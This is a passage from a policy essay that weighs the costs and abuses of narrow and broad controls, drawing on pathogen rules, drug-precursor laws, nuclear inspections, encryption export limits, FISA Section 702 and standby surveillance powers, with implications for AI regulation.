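The rules cannot account for all of this. Funding for research on likely bioweapons rose sharply after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend much of it on buildings and equipment before it publishes more. *Klebsiella* researchers presumably got no such increase, so the comparison does not remove this effect. Morse adds that the study ignored the kind of research being done, and that animal experiments in high-security laboratories had become more expensive. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, though that should have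 affected *Klebsiella* research too. Morse had some reason to look for other explanations, because he worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the programme, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules. The explanations are still good, so the 3.7 and 1.5 are better read as rough upper limits on the effect of the rules than as estimates of it.

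The same study found that the number of papers rose markedly after 2002, more institutions took part, and new researchers arrived, although many did not stay. These findings give little support to the fear that scientists would abandon the field. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In interviews, researchers said that collaboration had become slower and more tedious, mainly because of limits on sending samples and visiting laboratories.

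About 40% of select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had paid for security upgrades out of research money, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of respondents agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Most researchers working under the rules apparently thought some form of regulation was worth the burden, though the survey probably missed anyone who had left the field in frustration.

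The rules' benefits are even harder to establish. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, but none of thefts. Investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed that sample. The lack of reported thefts could mean that the rules deterred thieves or that hardly anyone was trying to steal pathogens. Many select agents also occur in nature, where someone with modest training could collect them. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for decades and would have had approved access under almost any rule.

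### The ingredients of methamphetamine

Much better data exist on controls on drug ingredients, because drug prices, arrests and hospital admissions can be tracked every month. Methamphetamine is also a fair test of controls at a chokepoint. Most recipes need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which only large industrial plants can make, and both are common cold and allergy medicines.

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of methamphetamine producers' ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Because the shutdown was so large and abrupt, something else is unlikely to have caused all of these changes at once.

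The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce. The shutdown relieved hospitals only briefly, even though conditions were close to ideal for a control of this kind because two companies supplied so much of the market.

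Drug producers recovered by switching to sources that the law had missed, as *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes. A 1988 law covered bulk powder but not tablets. Later laws covered more kinds of tablets but exempted those in blister packs, and many small producers ended up using medicines from ordinary pharmacies. So between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of cold medicines. Shops had to keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and limit how much each customer could buy. Most of these states also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers. A federal law in 2006 extended similar rules to the whole country. Each round of controls therefore affected more people who had no part in making illegal drugs.

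The states acted at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36% and production capacity by about 26%. But the drug did not become more expensive or less pure, and they found no significant change in positive drug tests or drug arrests. Users probably switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at about that time.

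These results have some weaknesses. The 36% fall covers only laboratories that the police discovered. If the new logbooks helped the police find laboratories, the true fall was larger. The drug tests came from employees and hospital patients, who are not typical of users. The tests also detect whether someone has taken methamphetamine in the past few days, but not how much, so they could miss a fall in consumption among people who kept using it. Even so, a large cut in supply should have raised the price.

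Closing laboratories had a benefit of its own, because they catch fire and leave toxic waste, but that benefit did not last either. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, shows that incidents involving laboratories fell until 2007 and then rose again. Groups of people were pooling purchases that were each within the legal limit, and producers had found a way to work in smaller batches. Some states linked their logbooks electronically to block purchases over the limit, which enforced the limit but did not reduce incidents. Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription, and incidents there fell.

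### What ordinary buyers paid

Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015), in *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, made the first attempt to price the burden on people with colds. They recruited 2,000 people online, paid each a dollar, and asked them to choose repeatedly between imaginary cold medicines with different prices and restrictions. The choices implied that a box would have to be $9.68 cheaper to make up for having to ask for it at the counter, and $14.17 cheaper to make up for needing a prescription, on top of whatever the respondent usually paid to see a doctor. Having to show identification made no significant difference.

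For every million boxes sold to people with colds, the burden would be nearly $10 million for counter sales and $14 million for prescriptions, which no official budget includes. These figures are uncertain, because people may give less attention to an imaginary price than to a real one. Respondents also appeared to like having a limit on their own purchases, an odd preference that suggests some of them were not weighing the options as the researchers intended. GAO examined the same question but lacked the data to say how prescription rules affected consumers overall.

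For almost two decades, many people who avoided the counter paid for a decongestant that did not work, a cost of the counter rule that nobody seems to have planned for. Manufacturers had replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine so that their products could stay on open shelves. Scientific American's *How Two Pharmacists Figured Out That Decongestants Don't Work*, written by one of the pharmacists, explains that this switch led him and a colleague to test oral phenylephrine, and that it did not work. In November 2024 the US drug regulator, the FDA, proposed to remove it from the list of approved oral decongestants for that reason. Better testing would have prevented this waste, so the restriction was only partly to blame. But a study done in the rule's first few years would have missed the cost.

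### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spends roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, the measures meant to show that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Some governments add voluntary contributions. The money pays for inspectors, seals, cameras, laboratory analysis and the study of satellite images. Around 190 states have safeguards agreements in force. Inspectors carry out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, so spending from the regular budget averages about €120,000 per site.

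This is small compared with the industry it covers. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty generate more than two-thirds of the world's nuclear electricity, and the IAEA inspects little of their industry. The other countries generate roughly 800 million megawatt-hours a year, so safeguards cost about €0.20 per megawatt-hour there, well under 1% of a typical wholesale price.

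The €160 million excludes what plant operators and national authorities spend on record-keeping, hosting inspectors, guards and export licensing. Even if these came to several times the IAEA's budget, safeguards would not explain why nuclear power is expensive. The early deaths that Winter and Bullock attribute to nuclear regulation come mainly from reactor safety rules, which serve a different purpose and have different inspectors, so those deaths don't belong in an estimate of the electricity lost to a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons.

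Safeguards were also cheap partly because they used to be narrow. Until 1991 inspectors mostly checked material that a state had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while passing its inspections. States then agreed on an optional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Most states have accepted it, and the budget is still small. But the inspectors deal with a few hundred large organisations that already keep careful records of an expensive material. This is about as favourable a case as one could find, so it is a poor guide to the cost of inspecting a hundred thousand laboratories.

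### Encryption and the *Bernstein* case

The United States treated encryption as a munition for most of the Cold War, which did little harm while armies and spies were almost the only users. By the 1990s banks, software companies and online shops needed it too. Companies could generally export only software with short keys, often 40 bits, so many made a weak version for foreigners and a strong one for Americans. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers.

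Strong encryption spread anyway. Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and it was soon available around the world. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper Chip, which offered strong encryption but let the government hold spare keys that the police could use with a court order. Companies and civil liberties groups objected, and the government abandoned the plan in 1996. That year the government also moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules, and in 2000 it dropped most of the remaining limits on retail and open-source products.

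Nobody has a reliable figure for the sales lost or the data stolen because of the controls. Some of the harm appeared long after the rules had ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The benefits are just as uncertain. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products, which would have helped American intelligence agencies, but the evidence for that is mostly secret.

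The controls also restricted what academics could publish. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with its human-readable source code. The State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence. He sued, arguing that making him get the government's permission before publishing was a prior restraint on speech. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges also found for him. The appeal court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

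The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects code as speech. People often cite *Bernstein* as having settled the question, but *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that it is not a binding precedent and that its reasoning applied narrowly to software used in academic research. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but that decision binds only the federal courts in four states.

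### Free speech and AI research

A government trying to restrict AI today would face the same problem. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the trained parameters, which are lists of numbers that computers use and people cannot read. The First Amendment does not protect chips, so controls on hardware have a legal advantage as well as a practical one.

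Restrictions on research would be the hardest to defend. If officials could classify an academic's findings and forbid their publication, courts would treat that as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might meet that test for a paper with working instructions for a weapon, but probably not by arguing generally that AI research might one day lead to dangerous systems.

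Nuclear secrecy is a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. But courts have hardly tested this. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

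Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing a model would be much easier to defend. Courts allow some licensing of speech if the procedure is fair, which in practice has meant clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Congress would have to pass a law first, and Mark and Scher worry that agency rulemaking could be too slow for AI. Scher works at MIRI, which favours a halt, so his caution about classifying research is more persuasive than the same view from an opponent of regulation. These are still predictions about how judges would rule, and a court might rule differently just after a disaster.

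### Why broad checks cost more liberty

Suppose a population of one billion contains 100 plotters, and a government has a detector that flags 99.9% of plotters and clears 99.9% of everyone else. That is much better than any real test of people's intentions, but it would flag about a million innocent people, and only about one in 10,000 of those flagged would be a plotter.

Now suppose the plotters need a rare input, and the government uses the same detector on the 10,000 orders for that input that suppliers receive each year.

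| What the detector checks | Plotters among them | Plotters caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people | 100 | about 100 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 orders, one from a plotter | 1 | about 1 | about 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 10,000 orders, 100 from plotters | 100 | about 100 | about 10 | 10 in 11 |

The detector is no better in the second and third rows, but it screens only people who order the input, and almost no innocent people do. To make one alarm in 11 real when screening a billion people, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a million.

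The difference affects both money and liberty. If an investigator needs ten hours to clear each false alarm, the broad check takes ten million hours, or about 5,700 people working full-time for a year, while the narrow one takes 100 hours. An agency without the staff for ten million hours of work will take shortcuts, such as putting everyone it has flagged on a list. The broad check also collects information about nearly a billion people whom it never flags.

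Continuous surveillance is worse than a single test because it tests everyone repeatedly. If the detector ran once a day and its errors were independent, an innocent person would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Real errors would probably cluster on the same people, such as chemists, hunters or novelists. Fewer people would then come under suspicion, but those who did would find it hard to escape. Bostrom's $140 per person has to cover dealing with these false alarms.

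None of this helps against something like "easy nukes", which needs no rare input. The arithmetic therefore does not refute Bostrom's case, but it shows how much a society would give up by moving from a narrow check to a broad one, and so the value of keeping a chokepoint working. The cold medicine laws also show how a narrow check can widen. Bulk ephedrine had few buyers, but almost everyone gets colds, and as Finlay and colleagues note, the rules provide no way to distinguish a customer with a blocked nose from one who is making drugs.

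### What the cheaper controls had in common

Narrow scope is the feature with the most support. IAEA inspectors visit a limited number of sites, whereas the pathogen rules became expensive partly because, from 2005, they applied the same security requirements to every select agent, including some that would make poor weapons. After complaints from scientists and advisers, President Obama ordered a tiered system in 2010, and officials chose 13 agents for the strictest controls. A rule can also create work beyond the projects it regulates. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018), which draws on interviews with researchers and safety staff about American biosecurity policies, points out that an institution may have to review all of its research proposals to find the few that a policy covers, so a count of regulated projects understates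 the work.

Automation helps when a machine can make most of the decision, as SecureDNA's tiny computing bill shows, but it cannot make a rule effective if the rule checks the wrong thing. The electronic logbooks for cold medicine worked as designed, yet the number of drug laboratories increased.

Companies benefit from having one clear standard. For *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) interviewed DNA suppliers and their customers, nearly all of whom said that the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what counted as good enough. Suppliers could not tell whether they were spending too much, and scientists did not know which orders a supplier might flag or what paperwork would clear them. Two of the three writers work for a group that campaigns for mandatory screening, and they don't say how many people they interviewed. But their finding fits the complaints of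 pathogen researchers, who told Berger and colleagues that inspectors interpreted the same rule differently. Every supplier should face the same rule, but that rule should still have tiers, with lighter requirements for less dangerous pathogens.

Controls can delay research even when they create no paperwork for researchers. Berger and colleagues heard that long vetting of new staff had held up research, and that some institutions had cut visiting scientist programmes or given up select agents altogether. Fast exemptions for people with a known, legitimate need would prevent much of this. Hovde and colleagues suggest giving screening companies a secure list of institutions already registered to work with select agents, similar to the faster airport lines for travellers checked in advance. Exemptions have to be easy to prove, because documenting them also takes time. They can also go to the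 wrong person, as one would have to Ivins.

The pattern of these four features comes from a handful of cases, and nobody has tested the features by varying one at a time. Nuclear inspections had nearly all the advantages, including rich operators and a scarce material, so we can't tell how much of their low cost came from good design.

### The data that would settle the question

Berger and colleagues found some figures on the administrative burden and direct expense of biosecurity rules, but little or nothing on the indirect effects, such as abandoned projects and lost expertise. Their interviews were too few to show how common each problem was. They propose that agencies estimate these effects before adopting a policy and then collect data to check the estimates.

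NSTM-6, the American policy on DNA screening, would be a good place to start, because officials still have time before it takes full effect to record how long researchers wait for DNA. After that, they could publish how many orders suppliers flag or refuse, how many of those are legitimate, how long exemptions take, and how many projects people drop or move abroad. Privately funded laboratories, which the policy does not cover, could serve as an imperfect comparison group, as *Klebsiella* research did for anthrax research, though many suppliers will screen both kinds of customer. If the government introduced the rules at different times in different institutions, researchers could use the method that worked for the cold medicine laws.

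Nvidia's new tracking requirement for AI chips applies only outside the United States. Comparing sales, delays and staff time at similar cloud companies inside and outside the country would give the first real estimate of what location checks cost. For any broad detector, the rate of false alarms among ordinary people matters most. A government could measure this rate on a few thousand paid volunteers before asking anyone else to accept the system.

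## Whether powers held in reserve stay in reserve

Any estimate of how much a control will reduce wealth and freedom assumes that the government will keep using it for its announced purpose, but a later government might not. This matters most for standby capacity, because its appeal depends on officials leaving it unused until an emergency.

### The turnkey objection and Bostrom's replies

In 2013 Julian Sanchez, an American privacy analyst, imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years. But the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and they would be "too potent a tool of control" in the hands of people who used them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. Bostrom quotes the passage in his warning about turnkey totalitarianism.

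Officials can promise to use surveillance cameras with restraint, but the promise doesn't bind their successors, who inherit the cameras. If there were a 1% chance each year that people who would abuse the cameras took power, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 years would be about 40%.

Bostrom first replies that structured transparency, including a requirement that several parties consent, could make abuse difficult. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building something both effective and "somewhat resistant" to other uses, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to succeed.

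Contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic gives this reply some support. Singapore's government said it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace infections. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations, and after an outcry parliament limited this to seven kinds of serious crime. Apple and Google had designed a different system, in which phones exchanged random codes and checked for matches themselves. No authority held a key that turned the codes into names, so the police had no central record to demand, but health officials learned much less about who had infected whom. Bostrom's panopticon could not protect anonymity nearly as well, because it has to identify a suspect in time to stop an attack.

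His second reply is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. But he does not show that this would lower the overall risk, because he does not compare the risk of building early with the risk of waiting. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance within 50 years of a crisis that leads to a crash surveillance programme, and that half of such programmes end in tyranny. Waiting then carries a 10% risk of tyranny. A system built in calm times carries its own risk whether or not the crisis comes, so to do better it would have to keep that risk below about 0.2% a year. It would also have to replace the crash programme if the crisis came.

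American history is discouraging on the last point. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that the executive had long spied on people for their political views. The act created a special court to approve surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered FISA's procedures too burdensome and collected communications without using them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The public found out in 2005. Congress then authorised similar surveillance, in 2007 for 180 days and in 2008 for several years. FISA did not stop the government from bypassing its procedures in a crisis, but it did provide a court that could later supervise the surveillance.

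Bostrom adds that the protection from a surveillance system might be worth having even if the system made totalitarianism somewhat more likely. Whether it is worth having again depends on how likely a black ball is.

### Whether the state is the greater danger

Some libertarians think Bostrom has misjudged where catastrophes come from. In *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Borders points out that nation-states have carried out all of the largest mass killings, and argues that nobody has found a way to regulate the regulators. His main example is weak because it relies on speculation that officials caused the Covid-19 pandemic by funding risky research, and the pandemic's origin remains unproven.

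A stronger version of the argument is that governments may have little incentive to use their powers well. Even if a black ball exists and a state can watch everyone, the state can stay rich and powerful without preventing pandemics, and it might even create one. Economists have long considered large farm subsidies wasteful, but nearly every country has them because they benefit a small, well-organised group. A government that cannot drop a bad subsidy may not use total surveillance wisely either. On this view, individuals should make most decisions about risky technology, since competition limits the damage from their mistakes.

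The economist Bryan Caplan worries more about how long a tyranny might last. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, he estimates that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians. These regimes tended to soften when a founder died and a less committed successor took over, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Their people and leaders could also see that freer countries were richer. Caplan fears that new technology could solve the problem of succession, and that a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. He guesses there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

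Bostrom's defenders reply that he describes what stopping a black ball would take, and does not assume that a government with the power to stop one would do so. They also argue that better vaccines or masks cannot replace surveillance in his scenario, because a black ball is by definition a technology that devastates civilisation under existing conditions. Critics answer that this makes surveillance necessary by definition too. Defenders add that the surveillance might be temporary and cover only certain activities during an unusually dangerous period.

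The historical record of killing is also a poor guide here. States killed more people than individuals did partly because only states had the means, and a black ball would change that. But surveilling citizens would not restrain a government's own laboratories, and the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The libertarian case is therefore persuasive against a worldwide panopticon under a single authority, but much weaker against screening DNA orders, since a tyrant would gain little from knowing who had tried to buy smallpox DNA.

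### How searches of foreign intelligence spread to Americans

No government has built Bostrom's system, so evidence about misuse has to come from smaller powers. One of the best documented is Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages from communications companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners. The FBI can search the collection for a particular American if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. As with a standby system, the government already has the means to look, and relies mainly on rules to keep officials from looking at the wrong people.

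The rules appeared to work at first. But from about 2016, government lawyers found a growing number of improper searches, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general. Many came from staff who misunderstood the legal standard, and some staff ran large batches of names under a single justification. In 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as carried out, violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

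The violations continued. Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* describes an April 2022 court opinion that revealed more than 278,000 improper searches. McBrien (2023) reports that they covered crime victims, people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. One batch covered 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. Many of the errors came from confusion and convenience, so they are better evidence of drift than of a plot. A standby system could drift in the same way even if nobody in charge intended to abuse it.

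The FBI then appeared to improve. It made staff write down their reasons for searches, required approval for sensitive ones and introduced penalties for repeated negligence. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American, and ordered the Justice Department to audit all such searches. The FBI counted 119,383 of them in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to the intelligence agencies' *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. DOJ OIG found that the widespread violations had apparently stopped and that most remaining errors were slips such as typing mistakes. But it had only a year of data and relied on other officials' judgements of which searches were improper, so it would not conclude that the problem was over.

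A secret court ruling in March 2026 supported that caution. The court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts narrow results to one American's messages without the approval, written reasons and records that the law requires. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* notes that eight days after the ruling, officials published a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance at 98.9%. At that rate, only about 80 of the searches counted in 2025 would have been improper. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* explains that officials had not logged the filtered searches, so auditors did not review them and the annual count left them out. The number of filtered searches is not public. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, had told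 Congress in January that the true total could be much higher because the FBI did not track all its searches (Goitein (2026)).

Defenders of Section 702 say that it is too valuable to lose. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the government attributes more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing to information collected under the section. That figure shows how often analysts use the information, but not how often they could have managed without it. Some officials told DOJ OIG that they feared staff had become too cautious and might miss a threat. Both sides' fears may be justified, since a rule can stop useful searches as well as improper ones.

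### Temporary powers that lasted

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, one for wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones and one for obtaining business records. Those two lapsed in March 2020, more than 14 years after they were first due to expire.

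The government also expanded its use of the provision on business records. Under a secret interpretation, the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of nearly every American's phone calls. The government did give up this power, but only after a leak. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, a federal oversight board then found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

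Another section allowed agents to search a home and tell the owner later. Its supporters had presented it as a tool against terrorism, although the text did not limit it to that use. In 2013 agents and police made 11,129 requests under it, most of them for drug cases and only 51 for terrorism cases.

Economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have looked for similar patterns across countries. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and some give the executive many more advantages than others. In "Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers", they found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the executive gained more from declaring an emergency. The effect was larger where emergencies were easier to declare. They had not expected this, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain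 power. But they are guessing at motives from data on deaths, and badly governed countries may simply be more likely to write such constitutions. Their research on terrorism is more direct, finding that repression generally increased after governments declared a state of emergency.

Political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency. Again, the crisis behind the emergency may have caused some of the decline. The studies are good reason to worry about emergency powers, but they can't show how much of the harm would have happened without those powers.

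### Access that others exploit

People outside the government may even be the ones who activate a reserve power. In 2003 Ericsson, a Swedish maker of telephone equipment, sent Vodafone's Greek network a software upgrade that included functions for legal wiretaps. Vodafone had not bought the separate program for ordering and recording taps, so the functions stayed off. In 2004 intruders secretly switched them on. Until March 2005 they listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister and several other ministers.

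Computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the attack in "The Athens Affair" (2007). The intruders' software copied calls to a set of prepaid phones and hid its own activity. Vodafone's network could tap calls, but the company lacked the program that would have let staff check active taps against a list of authorised ones. It discovered the intrusion only because a fault in the rogue software stopped some text messages from arriving. The company then deleted the software before the police could trace the phones, and no court has established who was responsible.

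The second case was much larger. A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build in the ability to tap calls. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft had named Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies. The hackers stole call records and listened to the calls of some people in government and politics. They also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, from which China could have learned which of its agents the FBI was watching.

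The hackers mostly got in through ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and could have stolen call records from a network with no wiretap system. The wiretap system, which Congress had required every company to create, gave them something more to steal. Both cases involve access to content, so they are most relevant to surveillance and to AI chips with a remote off switch. A thief would gain much less from SecureDNA's database, which holds no customers' sequences.

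### How people behave when they expect to be watched

Surveillance can also change the behaviour of people whom nobody investigates. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, tested this in "Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use" (2016). He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. With 32 months of data, he compared the articles' monthly views before and after June 2013, when news of the NSA's programmes broke.

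Views of articles about terrorism fell by about 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Comparison sets of less sensitive articles showed no similar change. The drop matters because reading about terrorism is legal, and people need to do it to follow the news or decide how to vote.

The study cannot show who stopped reading or why. Its data covered English-language readers everywhere, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with events, so a fall in visits at one moment could have several causes, though the comparison articles make some of them less likely. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect in Google searches across 11 countries, where people became less likely to use terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. The two kinds of data agree, but both results depend on the same event.

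Snowden revealed programmes that were already running. People might react less to a system the government had built but not switched on, if they believed it was off. But they would have no easy way to check, and distrust of the government could produce some of the same effect. Nobody appears to have measured how people react to a standby system.

### Which safeguards have a record

Governments have long used several of the safeguards proposed for standby systems. Others have worked only in technical settings where less was at stake.

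| Safeguard | Record with surveillance or emergency powers | Record elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Long and mixed | Common in ordinary laws |
| Split keys | No lasting example | Good for the internet's address system |
| Consent from several bodies | Long, but weak at ending a power already in use | Routine in large organisations |
| Narrow triggers | Long, with frequent widening | Promising for exact DNA matches |
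| Public logs | Partial and easy to evade | Good for website certificates |
| Courts | Long, with slow but real effects | Long |

*Expiry dates* force legislators to reconsider. Nearly every important reform of Section 702 came as part of a renewal. Renewals have also expanded the law. The 2024 renewal let agencies collect intelligence on the drug trade and required more kinds of companies to help them.

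Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance did not stop. The court had approved another year of collection in March, and the statute lets existing orders stay in effect until they expire, as Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Six days before the law expired, two senior senators had asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap. An expiry date is a much stronger limit if the equipment stops working without renewal, as in Buterin's proposal for chips that need new signatures every week.

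*Split keys* prevent one person from acting alone. Since 2010 the key that secures the internet's address system has stayed in guarded machines that staff can use only when several volunteers from different countries bring their cards to a broadcast ceremony. But keys can get lost. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun its election because decrypting the votes required keys from all three trustees and one had lost theirs.

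In a government system, who holds the pieces of a key matters more than the mathematics. Under the Clipper Chip plan of the 1990s, two agencies would each have kept half of every spare key, but both answered to the president. Similarly, one foundation controlled all the key servers in SecureDNA's prototype.

*Consent from several bodies* has the same weakness if one person appoints them all. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence both had to certify surveillance under Section 702, and the president chooses both. It also matters whether their consent is needed to start using a power or to stop. A 1976 law let Congress end a national emergency by a vote of both houses. Because of a Supreme Court decision in 1983, the president can veto such a vote, as Donald Trump did in 2019. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.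 It would probably work better if emergencies ended unless Congress voted to continue them. Buterin's rule that any of three bodies can let AI chips stop is still only a design, and it protects against running AI too long, which is a different danger.

*Narrow triggers* constrain less when their wording is vague. The standard "reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information" left so much room for judgement that FBI staff and government lawyers disagreed for years about what it meant. SecureDNA's exact matching leaves much less, but whoever maintains the hazard list can still add to it.

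Public logs have worked well for the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Anyone could check the logs, and browsers could refuse a certificate that was missing from them. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's own sites without permission. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

Surveillance agencies cannot publish the names they search for, but they could publish a coded record that an independent auditor could check later. The software would have to withhold results until it had recorded the search. A log is of little use if officials can search without leaving a record, as the FBI's experience with filters shows.

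*Courts* have changed what agencies do. The FISA court's 2018 ruling led the FBI to make staff justify their searches, and later orders led to further reforms. But improper searches remained common for at least three more years, and the court kept approving the programme. The FISA court also hears mainly from the government. CSIS's *Section 702*, which opposes a warrant requirement, says the court has ruled four times that searching the collection is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. An ordinary federal court in New York, where a defendant could challenge the government, reached the opposite conclusion in a ruling made public in 2025.

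Secrecy weakens courts further. In June 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, told colleagues that the March ruling described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden 2026). In April he had supported a 45-day extension of the law after the committee's leaders agreed to press for the ruling's publication, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, but by late October it had published neither.

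The people who run a safeguard need money and independence as well. The FBI's auditing office has always been short of staff, and in 2025 the bureau moved to merge it into another division. FBI leaders also considered letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve some searches for Americans. They told the Justice Department's inspector general that they had decided against it for now but might reconsider. A government that builds a standby system would need to keep its inspectors employed and trained through many quiet years, when cutting them would look like an easy way to save money.

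Politicians also judge a power by who holds it. Democratic support for renewing Section 702 collapsed in 2026 after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked in mortgage regulation, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats were again pushing for renewal by November. The Democrats' reaction to Pulte roughly illustrates Sanchez's point. A better test of a proposed power is whether its supporters would still want it under the leader they trust least.

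### Evidence that would settle the question

The court's approval for Section 702 runs out on 17 March 2027, which will be an early test of expiry dates. If Congress has not renewed the law and collection stops, expiry dates are stronger than they have looked. They are much weaker if the president continues collection by executive order. Publishing the March 2026 ruling, including the number of filtered searches, would show whether the FBI's improvement was real or whether some of the improper searches had continued unseen.

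Research on misuse also needs a more representative sample, because scandals attract more attention than an emergency power that sat unused for 40 years. Scholars could list every emergency power that a set of countries created in a given decade, then record which ones officials used, for what, and whether they ended on time. Comparing powers that had expiry dates or outside auditors with similar ones that did not would give the first good estimate of how much these safeguards help. If most of the powers stayed unused, Sanchez's objection would matter less for modest standby systems, though a few failures could still rule out something like the panopticon.

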